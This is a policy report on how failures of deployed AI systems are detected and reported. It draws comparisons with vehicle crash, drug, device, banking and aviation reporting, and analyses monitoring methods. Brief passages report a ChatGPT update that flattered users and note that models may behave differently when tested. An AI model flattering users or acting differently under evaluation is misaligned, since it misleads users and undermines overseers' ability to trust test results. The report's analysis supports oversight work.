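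The order has helped NHTSA find at least one dangerous pattern. In October 2024 the agency noticed four reports of Teslas crashing in sun glare, fog or dust while using the company's "Full Self-Driving" assistance system. One of the cars had killed a pedestrian. The four similar crashes gave NHTSA a reason to open a preliminary investigation, which covered about 2.4 million vehicles. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes and moved to a deeper investigation, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). The day after Tesla reported the fatal crash, it had begun to update the software that detects poor visibility. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

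However, Tesla filed that report seven months after the pedestrian died. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla, lists many other reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash. The agency also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which NHTSA staff had read about in a newspaper. Tesla told investigators that limitations in its internal data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thinks Tesla may have failed to report some crashes as a result.

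The reporting deadline starts when a company receives "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines notice broadly enough to include an unverified complaint or a news story, but a company doesn't have to report a crash it hasn't heard about. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise assistance system. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. It was already collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set this up to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company that can monitor its vehicles remotely to look for reportable crashes. The incident deadlines in AI laws have the same weakness, and a chatbot developer could similarly use its logs to improve the product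 without checking them for injuries.

A rule that requires companies to report only the incidents they know about can also make a careful company look dangerous. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer that collects good crash data remotely may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain.

A report filed on time can still omit the most important fact, and a check of filing dates would not reveal the omission. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then moved off, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise filed the one-day and ten-day reports that the order then required, but neither mentioned the dragging, according to NHTSA's *Consent Order*. The agency told the press that it found the omission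 by watching a video it had requested from Cruise, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise* (2024). Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty and added details to four other reports.

### Missing mileage, and danger without a crash

NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. A company that reports 100 crashes may be much safer than one that reports 20 if its vehicles drove a hundred times as far. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that such counts are useful for spotting incidents but can't support claims about which system is safer.

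Researchers have had to get mileage figures from other sources. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used an industry association's mileage estimates to calculate that automated vehicles had about 9.4 reported incidents per million miles in 2024 and 5.4 in 2025. Mileage grew about 3.3 times over the same period, so the total number of incidents nearly doubled. Someone who looked only at the total would conclude that the technology was getting more dangerous. But some of the fall in the rate may also be misleading, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes in June 2025.

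For Waymo alone, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) estimated mileage from the milestones the company had announced. Plausible totals ranged from 100 million miles, which gives 6.3 crashes per million miles, to 130 million, which gives 4.8. With that much uncertainty, a real difference between two companies' crash rates could go undetected.

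The order also misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The agency thought similar earlier incidents were likely, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents, according to Michigan Public (2025).

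Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles that December, but the problem continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation agency, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Investigators could reconstruct this partly because the bus carried cameras that record vehicles passing it illegally. *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (Popa, 2026) reports that NHTSA demanded solutions from the industry in July 2026 because robotaxis had also driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances.

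NHTSA had already imposed a better version of its order on Cruise as part of a settlement. Cruise had to report its mileage in each postal district every 90 days, along with any traffic violations it knew about, including those that nobody had ticketed. Under similar terms, Waymo would have had to report the missing mileage and the school-bus incidents it knew about. But the settlement applied only to Cruise, which NHTSA says has since stopped operating.

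### Drug reactions

When American drug manufacturers learn of a serious reaction that the drug's label doesn't mention, they have 15 days to tell the FDA. But it is usually doctors and patients who notice reactions, and they have no duty to report them, so manufacturers often learn of a reaction only if a doctor or patient chooses to report it.

Adverse drug reactions usually go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies in which researchers searched intensively for reactions, for example by going through patients' records, and then checked how many had reached the reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. General practitioners were better at reporting serious reactions, but still failed to report most of them.

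García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) found in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* that doctors' knowledge and attitudes have a good deal to do with underreporting. Many doctors believe that only serious reactions need reporting, put off the paperwork, or aren't sure that the drug caused the reaction. A shorter reporting deadline for manufacturers would not address any of these problems.

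The reports are still useful because regulators can spot unusual patterns without a complete count. They can compare the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction with the share for all other drugs. Suppose 30 of the FDA's 1,000 reports about a new painkiller mention liver failure, as do 3,000 of its million reports about other drugs. The shares are 3% and 0.3%, and dividing the first by the second gives a "proportional reporting ratio" of ten. Under one common rule of thumb, a reaction is a signal worth investigating if the ratio is at least two, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test rules out chance.

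If doctors report only 6% of reactions, both shares stay the same, provided doctors underreport liver failure to the same degree for the painkiller as for other drugs. That assumption fails if, for example, a newspaper story about the painkiller prompts hundreds of doctors to report old cases. The ratio would then jump although the drug had not changed. A regulator can use the ratio to decide where to look, but not to determine how many patients the drug has harmed.

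This kind of system works best for reactions that are rare and distinctive. Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001, after the FDA received reports of 31 American deaths from severe muscle breakdown. Few other things cause this condition, so doctors had reason to suspect the drug. FDA researchers later found that doctors had reported fatal cases at least 16 times as often per prescription for cerivastatin as for other drugs of the same type.

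The painkiller Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common among the older people who took it. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect an arthritis pill. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004, after five years on sale, when a clinical trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it as among people taking a placebo. More complete reporting might have helped, but a comparison group was needed to show that the drug increased heart attacks.

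Hazell and Shakir say that the effect of under-reporting on public-health decisions still needs research, so the 94% figure doesn't mean that regulators miss 94% of dangerous drugs. Letting more groups of people report also helps. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) found that British patients reported different kinds of reactions than professionals did, and that their reports produced possible signals that professionals' reports alone had not.

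### Medical devices that use AI

Medical devices are the closest of these examples to the medical chatbot, because some of them already use AI to read scans or predict which patients will deteriorate. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions that injured nobody. Hospitals must report deaths within ten working days. As written, these rules are stronger than those for drugs, because the people who see the harm must report it.

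Many reports to the FDA about medical devices that use AI lack the information needed to assess what went wrong. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports and found that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 of them. Another 148, about a third, contained too little information to tell. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) linked 943 reports to 823 such devices over more than a decade. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, and important details were often missing. Some faults probably went unreported, since it is unlikely that hundreds of devices never had a reportable one.

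The reporting form was designed for physical products, with spaces for a lot number and an expiry date. It works well enough for a cracked pump, because a nurse can see the crack and the manufacturer can examine the pump. But if an AI tool misses a tumour, the scan is marked as normal. The patient may learn of the cancer a year later at a different hospital, where nobody knows that an AI tool read the first scan.

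Some failures show up only as a higher error rate, rather than as distinct events. If a diagnostic tool's accuracy falls from 94% to 88% after a hospital buys a new scanner, no single wrong answer looks different from the mistakes the tool was already making, so somebody has to compare its answers with correct diagnoses before and after the change. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) propose doing this with formal statistical tests. They note that correct diagnoses often arrive late or are expensive to obtain, and that an average can hide a decline among one group of patients. They also say that clinicians currently check such tools only sporadically, so patients may be harmed before anyone notices a decline.

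Dolin and colleagues cite a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The figure appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024), which examined the public approval documents for 692 devices and found a prospective post-market study in 9% of them. The true share with a plan is probably higher, because a manufacturer could have a plan that these documents leave out. Even so, the public has no evidence of planned monitoring for most of these devices, and the duty to report injuries has not produced that evidence.

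### Suspicious transactions

Unlike doctors, who report too little, banks report too much. In fiscal year 2023 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity. It also received nearly 21 million reports of cash transactions above $10,000, which banks had to file even when they suspected nothing.

A bank risks a large fine if it fails to report a money launderer, but reporting an honest customer costs it almost nothing because the law protects it from being sued over the report. Suppose a missed crime carries a $1 million fine and the regulator discovers one missed crime in ten. The expected penalty for not reporting a criminal transaction is then $100,000. If a report costs $200 to prepare, the bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a one-in-500 chance of being criminal. Raising the fine to $10 million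 lowers that threshold to one in 5,000. The higher fine adds thousands of reports about honest people without giving investigators more time to read them.

The economist Előd Takáts analysed this problem in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, excessive fines make banks report so many transactions that the government can no longer tell which ones they really suspect. He recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. In the example with the $1 million fine, an $800 fee would raise the cost of a report to $1,000, so the bank would report only transactions with more than a 1% chance of being criminal. A fee set too high would discourage reports the government needs.

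The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 of its members about their work in 2017. Those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. This measure misses reports that investigators find in the database and use without contacting the bank, so it favors the institute's case for lighter rules. GAO estimated from a 2020 survey of six federal law-enforcement agencies that 72% of staff who worked on investigations and prosecutions had used bank reports between 2015 and 2018. Many reports that lead nowhere at first may therefore help with a later case, but this doesn't show that 4.6 million reports a year are better than one million.

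Banks can file many reports and still fail to monitor the right transactions. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in October 2024, prosecutors said its automated system had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years. The bank had decided which transactions the system would check, and its staff couldn't report suspicions about transactions that nobody had examined.

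The $10,000 cash rule doesn't require judging whether a transaction is suspicious, so a clerk can apply it without training. But criminals know the threshold, and some deposit $9,000 at a time. Banks have to treat such patterns as suspicious, so the simple rule still has to be combined with the vaguer rule on suspicious activity. A fixed threshold is safer where nobody is trying to get around it. The $1,000 damage threshold for robotaxi crashes is an example, because nobody plans the crashes to stay below it.

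### Aviation's two systems

Aircraft operators must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately of any accident, and of listed incidents such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. An airline would struggle to overlook or hide one of these events. Professional investigators then examine the wreckage and the flight recorders. Regulators also know the number of flights and hours flown, so they can calculate accident rates.

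Mandatory accident reports don't cover mistakes that nearly caused an accident, so they can't be used to warn people about those mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their approach clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

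In 1976, the US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is voluntary and confidential. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send their accounts to NASA, which has no power to punish them. Specialists with aviation experience read the accounts, remove names, and alert airlines or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to urgent hazards. The FAA generally won't fine a pilot or suspend their licence for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People have submitted more than two million reports.

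The arrangement gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. A fine for failing to report would hardly do that when nobody else saw the mistake. But it also biases the reports, because pilots who think they may have broken a rule have more reason to write than pilots who just saw something odd. NASA warns that the number of reports doesn't show how often a problem occurs. Confidential reports are good for learning what can go wrong and why, but mandatory ones are better for counting how often it does.

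Neither kind of reporting prevents an accident unless someone acts on the reports. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then reviewed records of 944,179 flights to and from the airport over about three years. It found 15,214 times when an airliner and a helicopter had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, including 85 when they were much closer. The government had enough data to identify the danger before the collision, but it had left the helicopter route open.

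### When a fixed reporting duty works

Fixed reporting duties work best for events that are easy to observe, such as an air bag failing to inflate. A doctor, by contrast, has to judge whether a pill caused a heart attack, and a bank clerk has to guess at a customer's motives. The less obvious the event, the more a report depends on the reporter's judgement and incentives. Penalties then have to be set carefully, because heavy ones can lead to millions of defensive reports and light ones give companies little reason to look for harm.

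Someone must also be responsible for noticing the event. Ford could monitor its cars but had no duty to monitor them for such events, whereas Austin's school district had put cameras on its buses to catch drivers who passed them. A duty to report needs to be paired with a duty to search, as Polinsky and Shavell's model of disclosure also suggests. That search duty could be prescriptive or management-based. TD Bank's case shows the risk of letting a company choose what to search without anyone checking its choice.

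Reports are easier to compare when they share a format. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), for example, compares 1,493 crashes that companies reported to NHTSA. But the format has to suit the failure, and investigators learn little about a misread scan from a form designed for broken pumps. Regulators also need to know how much a product is used, in miles, flights or prescriptions, to judge whether it has many reports because it is dangerous or because it is popular. This is probably the easiest requirement to add to a reporting rule, because companies usually know how much people use their products. When they don't, the drug regulators' ratio is a reasonable substitute, but it can't measure the total harm.

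Finally, the regulator needs enough skilled people to read the reports and the power to act on them. NHTSA's staff recognised a pattern in four Tesla reports and noticed what Cruise had left out. They would probably have missed both if they had received four million reports.

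## What can be seen of an AI model's failures after release?

An AI company can notice an outage within minutes, but it may never learn that its chatbot told a parent to give a toddler too much medicine. Detection depends largely on who holds the relevant records and whether a single failure looks wrong to the person who sees it. Developers have several ways to look for failures, but each misses some kinds, and researchers have not agreed on how to measure their effectiveness.

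### Who holds the information

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) divides information about deployed AI models into three types. Integration information covers which products contain a model, and which industries and countries use those products. Usage information comes from people's interactions with a product, and includes conversation logs, complaints and records of what an AI agent did. Impact and incident information covers harm, near misses and wider effects on society.

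Different parties usually hold each type of information. With the pharmacy chatbot, the chain has the conversations and the family knows about the overdose. A cloud company may also host the model on its servers. It knows how many requests the chain sends and processes the conversations, but the chain expects it to keep them confidential. Sometimes one company fills several of these roles. OpenAI develops, hosts and runs ChatGPT, so it can see much more of what happens in ChatGPT than in Duolingo Max, a language-learning app that another company built on an OpenAI model.

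The three types are most useful together. If ten poison centres each reported an overdose that followed a chatbot's advice, integration information might reveal that seven of the chatbots used the same model. The logs might then show that the bad answers began after a particular update.

Outsiders can rarely make these connections. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that researchers often have to reconstruct integration data from surveys, public registers and companies' voluntary reports. Companies collect usage data inconsistently. Reporting to public AI incident databases is voluntary, and the databases are hard to combine. Governments get comparable data from other industries. Stein and Dunlop point out that Britain's statistics office continuously receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers.

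### Reading a sample of conversations

The simplest way to look for failures is to have people read some conversations. If they choose the conversations at random, they can also estimate how often failures happen, but a sample with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

Suppose doctors read 10,000 randomly chosen health conversations and find no dangerous advice. The true rate could still be about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance (0.9997^10,000) of containing no dangerous advice, and statisticians conventionally treat 3 in 10,000 as the highest rate consistent with such a sample. On a service with a million health conversations a day, about 300 of them would contain dangerous advice.

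This limit also holds only if the doctors recognise every failure. If they miss half, the true rate could be 6 in 10,000. The sample is even less informative about small groups of users. If only 200 of the conversations were in Portuguese, their failure rate could be as high as 1.5%. The company could deliberately read more Portuguese conversations, but it would first have to suspect a problem there.

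### Checking every conversation with software

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, such as "safe" and "possibly dangerous". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers use classifiers in layers. Fast classifiers screen messages during a conversation, and slower, more thorough ones then examine the conversations that the fast ones flagged. From time to time, other software searches the stored logs for patterns that the first layers missed.

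Classifiers can check every conversation, but when failures are very rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose one conversation in a million contains a failure, and a classifier catches 99% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. In a billion conversations, it would catch 990 of the 1,000 failures but also flag about a million harmless conversations, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. If a reviewer spent a minute on each alarm, checking them all would take about 16,700 hours, or a year's work for eight people.

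Adding a second classifier that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would cut the flagged cases to about 980 real failures and 1,000 false alarms, which one person could read in a week. In practice the mistakes would probably be related, because a novelist's questions about poison could easily mislead both classifiers.

False alarms are much less of a problem when the fault is common. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft between June 2020 and February 2024. Of the generative AI incidents that automated monitors reported, 11.0% were false alarms, compared with 3.8% for Microsoft's other cloud services. One of these monitors raised an alarm when more than 4% of requests failed within an hour. Lowering the 4% limit or shortening the hour would make it more sensitive, but engineers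 would then have to investigate more false alarms, which delays work on real incidents.

### Summaries that protect privacy

Developers also use software to summarise what people do with a model, so that analysts don't have to read private conversations. Anthropic's system, Clio, extracts the main features of each conversation, groups similar conversations into clusters and describes each cluster. An analyst might learn that 4,000 conversations last week were about children's painkillers without seeing what anyone wrote. Nobody has to choose the clusters beforehand, so Clio can reveal uses that the company didn't expect. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) describes Clio's goal as finding "unknown unknowns". OpenAI has published an analysis that sorts conversations into categories chosen in advance. Fixed categories make it easier to compare features of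 the conversations, but an unexpected kind of failure may not fit any of them.

Clio filters out private details, but an attacker may be able to reconstruct some of them. Google's system, Urania, adds random noise so that its results would be nearly the same with or without any one person's conversation, a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. Systems of this kind also tend to leave out very small categories, which could reveal something about the few people in them. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) warn in *SHIP* that these systems can therefore miss topics that come up too rarely to pass the privacy threshold.

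This is a serious drawback for monitoring, because the most dangerous failures are often rare. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a Microsoft study of Copilot conversations, used a simpler precaution and reported only totals that covered more than 200 users. The medical chatbot's dangerous answers, at about twenty a day, would take over ten days to pass a threshold like that, and only if the software put them all in the same category.

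The strictest privacy systems also make it hard to investigate a suspicious pattern. Google's analysts could not view individual images or conversations when they used Urania for *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026), a study of how people create and edit images. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a system that shows the provider only anonymised totals. An analyst who noticed a cluster of odd answers about painkillers couldn't open one to check the dose unless the company had kept a separate way to read flagged conversations.

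### Reports from users

Users can report failures, for example with a thumbs-down button or a complaint form. This seems to matter more for AI than for other software. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% for its other cloud services. Users often noticed when the service was running normally but the model's answers were bad. Part of the gap in reporting rates may have been temporary, because nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview.

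But users can only report failures they recognise, and a parent who asks a model for the right dose of a medicine may not notice that the answer is wrong. A participant in one of the workshops run by Rao and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only unhappy users to answer them. *Aggregated Individual Reporting* proposes pooling individual reports about a particular system, which could reveal patterns that no single report would establish.

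### Repeating the same test

A developer can also test the model at regular intervals. It might put the same 500 medical questions to the chatbot every night and compare the responses with doctor-approved answers. This is a good way to notice a sudden change after an update. But over time people's questions may become less like those 500, and a model may behave differently when tested.

Grading real conversations avoids both problems but takes more work. To detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90%, a company would need to grade about 430 answers from before the change and 430 from after. To detect a fall from 95% to 94%, it would need about 8,000 from each period. These figures allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real fall. A company that ran such a test on each of 100 subjects would get about five false alarms each time, even if nothing had changed.

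Dolin and colleagues suggest a sequence of tests for AI tools that make diagnoses or predictions. The first tests check for changes in the data, such as older patients or a new scanner. If something has changed, the next test checks whether accuracy has fallen by more than an agreed amount, and the last identifies which patients are affected. The first tests are relatively easy because a hospital can run them without knowing the correct diagnoses. But accuracy can also fall when the patients stay the same. For example, if doctors lower the recommended dose of a drug, a tool that still gives the old dose is wrong. Dolin and colleagues deliberately left language models out of their proposal because monitoring is still an unsolved problem even for simpler tools.

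### Six kinds of failure

How visible a failure is depends on its kind. The times in this table are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Failure | Who could notice | How late | Could anyone trace the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage or plain error | Host, developer, users | Minutes or hours | Usually, from technical logs |
| Slow decline in quality | Developer, if it repeats tests; regular users | Weeks or months | Often, if the company recorded every change |
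| Misuse | Developer or host; victims | Seconds if a classifier recognises it; otherwise after the harm, or never | Often to an account, less often to a person |
| Harm to a user that surfaces elsewhere | Families, doctors, police | Days to years | Only if someone asks about AI and the conversation still exists |
| Bias visible only in aggregate | Anyone with data on many people's outcomes | Months or years | Sometimes, by comparing similar people |
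| Effects spread over many deployers | Anyone who can combine the deployers' data | Months or years | Rarely |

Outages are the easiest failures to notice, but their causes can be hard to find. Chen, Yan and colleagues found that one symptom could have several causes. A slow service might be due to failing hardware, a wrong setting or a software bug, and faulty chips can make a model produce gibberish, which looks like a fault in the model itself. Generative AI incidents took about 70% longer to resolve than incidents in other services.

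A slow decline is harder to notice, as with the diagnostic tool that became less accurate after a hospital bought a new scanner. A chatbot user who gets one poor answer will probably just ask again. The company can trace the cause more easily if it has kept a dated record of every change to the model, its filters and its standing instructions. Without one, it may not be able to tell whether the model got worse or people started asking harder questions.

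A user who misuses a model has no reason to complain, because the model did what they wanted. A classifier may detect a request for help with a scam, but the same words can serve an innocent or a harmful purpose. Someone who asks which mushrooms are deadliest could be a worried parent or a poisoner. Rao and colleagues note that even Clio cannot definitively determine a user's intentions. The victim of a scam sees the message but usually doesn't know whether a model helped to write it, or which one.

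The toddler's overdose comes to light at a hospital, outside the developer's view. An emergency doctor will ask what the child took and how much, but may not ask where the parent got the dose. If the parent does mention the pharmacy's chatbot, the doctor probably won't know which company made the model. Nothing then links the dangerous answer in the logs to the overdose in the hospital's records. A classifier that recognised the wrong dose could let the developer find the answer without the hospital's records. Otherwise, somebody has to connect the two.

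Bias can be invisible in every individual case. Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants, and it selects 30% of one group for interview but only 25% of an equally qualified group. A rejected applicant learns only that they didn't get an interview, which happens to most applicants in both groups. A statistical test would probably show that the difference wasn't due to chance if each group had 1,000 applicants, but probably not if each had 100. Whoever runs the test also needs to know which group each applicant belongs to, and the model's developer usually doesn't.

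If 50 small employers used the same model and each had 100 applicants from each group, none of them could be confident that anything was wrong, although their combined data would leave little doubt. Similarly, if 500 pharmacies each saw one wrong dose a year, each would probably treat it as a fluke. Rao and colleagues quote a concern that a harm may be spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". Even a complete set of incident reports would miss a harm like that, because no single event would count as an incident.

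### Where the records run out

Some failures would leave no usable record even if every company wanted to investigate them. One reason is that some developers publish their models' weights, which lets people run their own copies. If a business runs its copy through a cloud company, that company still handles the traffic, but a copy on someone's own computer may leave no log that anyone else can see. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling AI models in use, and found that 15 already had a technical basis in commercial products. But the ratings were for models that major commercial providers run, and Ansari treats private copies as a gap in coverage.

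Private copies also make a failure harder to correct after someone discovers it. As one participant in the NIST workshops said, open-weight models are "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people install it. The failure may not be in the original model, because anyone with the weights can retrain their copy. Developers could not obey a rule that required them to monitor every use of such a model.

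Records can also disappear. If the pharmacy chain deletes conversations after 30 days, and a doctor asks about one after 60, nobody can check what the chatbot said. Some business customers ask their AI providers not to store anything. Even a complete conversation may not be enough to explain why the model gave a wrong dose. An investigator would also want to know which version was running, what standing instructions it had and which documents it had looked up. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping this kind of information, along with records of who approved each change.

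EU data-protection law, however, generally bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and has stricter rules for health data. Rao and colleagues report that activity logs may contain personal data that companies can't legally share without consent, and that companies' privacy promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. The pharmacy chain might therefore be unable to send the developer the conversation needed to correct the fault. Removing names only partly solves this. Research cited by Sidhu and colleagues shows that people can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data.

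These restrictions protect people from real dangers. Stein and Dunlop warn that governments could limit political freedom by scanning people's conversations with AI. A law that simply required more monitoring could therefore do harm, particularly in a country where the government punishes its critics.

Failures are also harder to see when AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, work across several companies' systems. Suppose a traveller asks one company's assistant to book a flight to San José, Costa Rica. The assistant passes the request to an airline's agent as "San Jose". The airline's agent books a flight to San Jose, California, and sends a payment request to a bank's agent. The airline's log shows a valid booking and the bank's log shows a valid payment. Only someone who could see both the original request and the booking would know that anything had gone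 wrong.

Sidhu and colleagues say that agents' existing memory systems may not support this kind of investigation. Rao and colleagues found similar problems with logs scattered across different systems. One proposed solution is to give each agent an identifier, so that investigators can follow a task from one company to the next. But identifiers are not yet standardised, and the times and details of an agent's actions could identify its user.

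### Few agreed measures

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues is the broadest account of these difficulties. Its most basic finding is that no trusted standards or guidelines exist for monitoring methods and tools. "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how," one workshop participant said. Others asked whether "continuous" really means continuous, and whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools now on sale.

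Participants were more concerned about how to measure than what to measure when checking whether a system still works as intended. They wanted agreed baselines for normal performance and "deviation thresholds" for how far performance can fall before somebody has to act. They also lacked good sets of correct answers to compare a model's answers with. The main difficulty in checking whether a system obeys the law was knowing what to look for. How people interact with AI came up relatively more often among participants than in the published papers, which may mean researchers have neglected the subject.

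Some of the difficulties have little to do with measurement. Monitoring is expensive, qualified staff are hard to find, and companies are under pressure to release products quickly. An employer may not know which AI systems its staff use, because some employees use personal accounts at work.

These findings are the informed opinions of workshop participants. The participants were not a random sample, so their comments don't show how common each problem is. The workshops took place in April and May 2025, and the literature review ended that June, so the report may also miss some recent progress.

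Later reviews found much the same situation, though. Ziosi and colleagues reported in April 2026 that practices for monitoring how people use AI applications were inconsistent and rarely standardised. In July, Sidhu and colleagues called the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting a significant gap. They also compared the published safety frameworks of 11 developers. Seven clearly described monitoring users, six did so for outputs, and six gave people a clear way to report problems. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA clearly described how to attribute outputs or downstream use, for example by putting an identifiable mark in what a model produces. The companies may do more than they publish, but an outsider couldn't use these documents to compare how well they monitor.

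Even researchers who work on the same technique have trouble comparing results. Chen, Ni and colleagues found no common basis for judging how useful privacy-preserving summaries are, because each team had tested its system in a way that suited that system. They proposed using each summary to answer the same questions and checking the answers. This test measures how accurately a summary describes a set of conversations, which is useful but different from finding a rare and dangerous answer from the model.

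### What happens if a rule fixes the method or the threshold?

A fixed threshold can work well for outages and plain errors, because companies can count failed requests automatically and agree on what counts as one. Microsoft's limit of 4% in an hour may be sensible for these failures. The same limit would be far too high for dangerous medical advice, because it would allow 40,000 dangerous answers a day on a service with a million health conversations a day. A regulator would need a different threshold for each kind of failure, and for many kinds nobody has established a normal rate. Dolin and colleagues let users of their test decide how large a fall in accuracy is acceptable, because that depends on what the monitored tool is for.

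If a rule required every developer to read 10,000 random conversations, a sample with no failures would assure the public that the overall failure rate was at most about 3 in 10,000. That could mean up to one failure every three days or so for a service with 1,000 conversations a day, and up to 300,000 failures a day for a service with a billion. The regulator could require larger samples from larger services, but random reading is a poor way to find a one-in-a-million failure at any realistic sample size.

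A rule requiring a classifier that catches 99% of failures would also have to limit false alarms, because a company could catch every failure by flagging every conversation. Checking the 99% figure would require a large set of known failures. There may be too few real examples of rare failures, so the company would have to write artificial ones. A classifier could do well on those and still miss failures that nobody had thought of.

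Any single method would also miss some kinds of failure. Reading conversations doesn't reveal that 50 employers are all rejecting the same group of applicants too often, and a count of outages won't include a wrong dose. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of looking where data are easy to get. A legal requirement could strengthen this habit if companies assigned most of their monitoring staff to the number that the inspector checks. The required method might also become outdated quickly. One paper that Rao and colleagues cite predicts that standards written today are "unlikely to be sufficient in a year".

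These are good reasons not to write one monitoring method into a statute yet. An inspector would also struggle to judge a method that a company chose for itself, because the inspector would lack the same baselines and correct answers. A rule can be more specific about the records that nearly every method needs. It could require companies to record which version of a model gave each answer, count conversations by product and language, and keep flagged conversations for a fixed period. It could also require deployers to pass reports of harm to the developer. An inspector can check all of this without deciding which classifier is best. The period for keeping conversations would have to be short enough to satisfy privacy law and long enough for a doctor to ask about one.

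## How have real AI failures come to light?

Most publicly known AI failures came to light through users, families, journalists or courts. The companies' own monitoring had a mixed record in the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026. When Anthropic's models got worse, customers noticed a decline that the company's tests had not detected. OpenAI's software did flag the future Tumbler Ridge shooter's account eight months before the attack, but OpenAI decided not to tell the police.

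A company may fail to detect a problem because its monitoring doesn't reveal it, or may respond inadequately to a problem its software or staff have already detected. More monitoring may improve detection without improving the response.

| Failure | First known warning | How long it lasted | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update that flattered users, April 2025 | OpenAI's expert testers, before release | About five days | OpenAI had no test for flattery and overrode the testers' doubts |
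| Worse answers from Claude, August to September 2025 | Users | About a month | Anthropic's tests missed the decline |
| Worse results from Claude Code, March to April 2026 | Users | Nearly seven weeks | Tests missed two causes, and Anthropic had knowingly accepted a third |
| Adam Raine's conversations about suicide, 2024 to 2025 | OpenAI's software, according to his family | At least four months | The conversations continued after the software flagged them |
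| The Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, 2025 to 2026 | OpenAI's software, then its staff | Eight months from ban to shooting | OpenAI didn't tell the police and then missed a second account |

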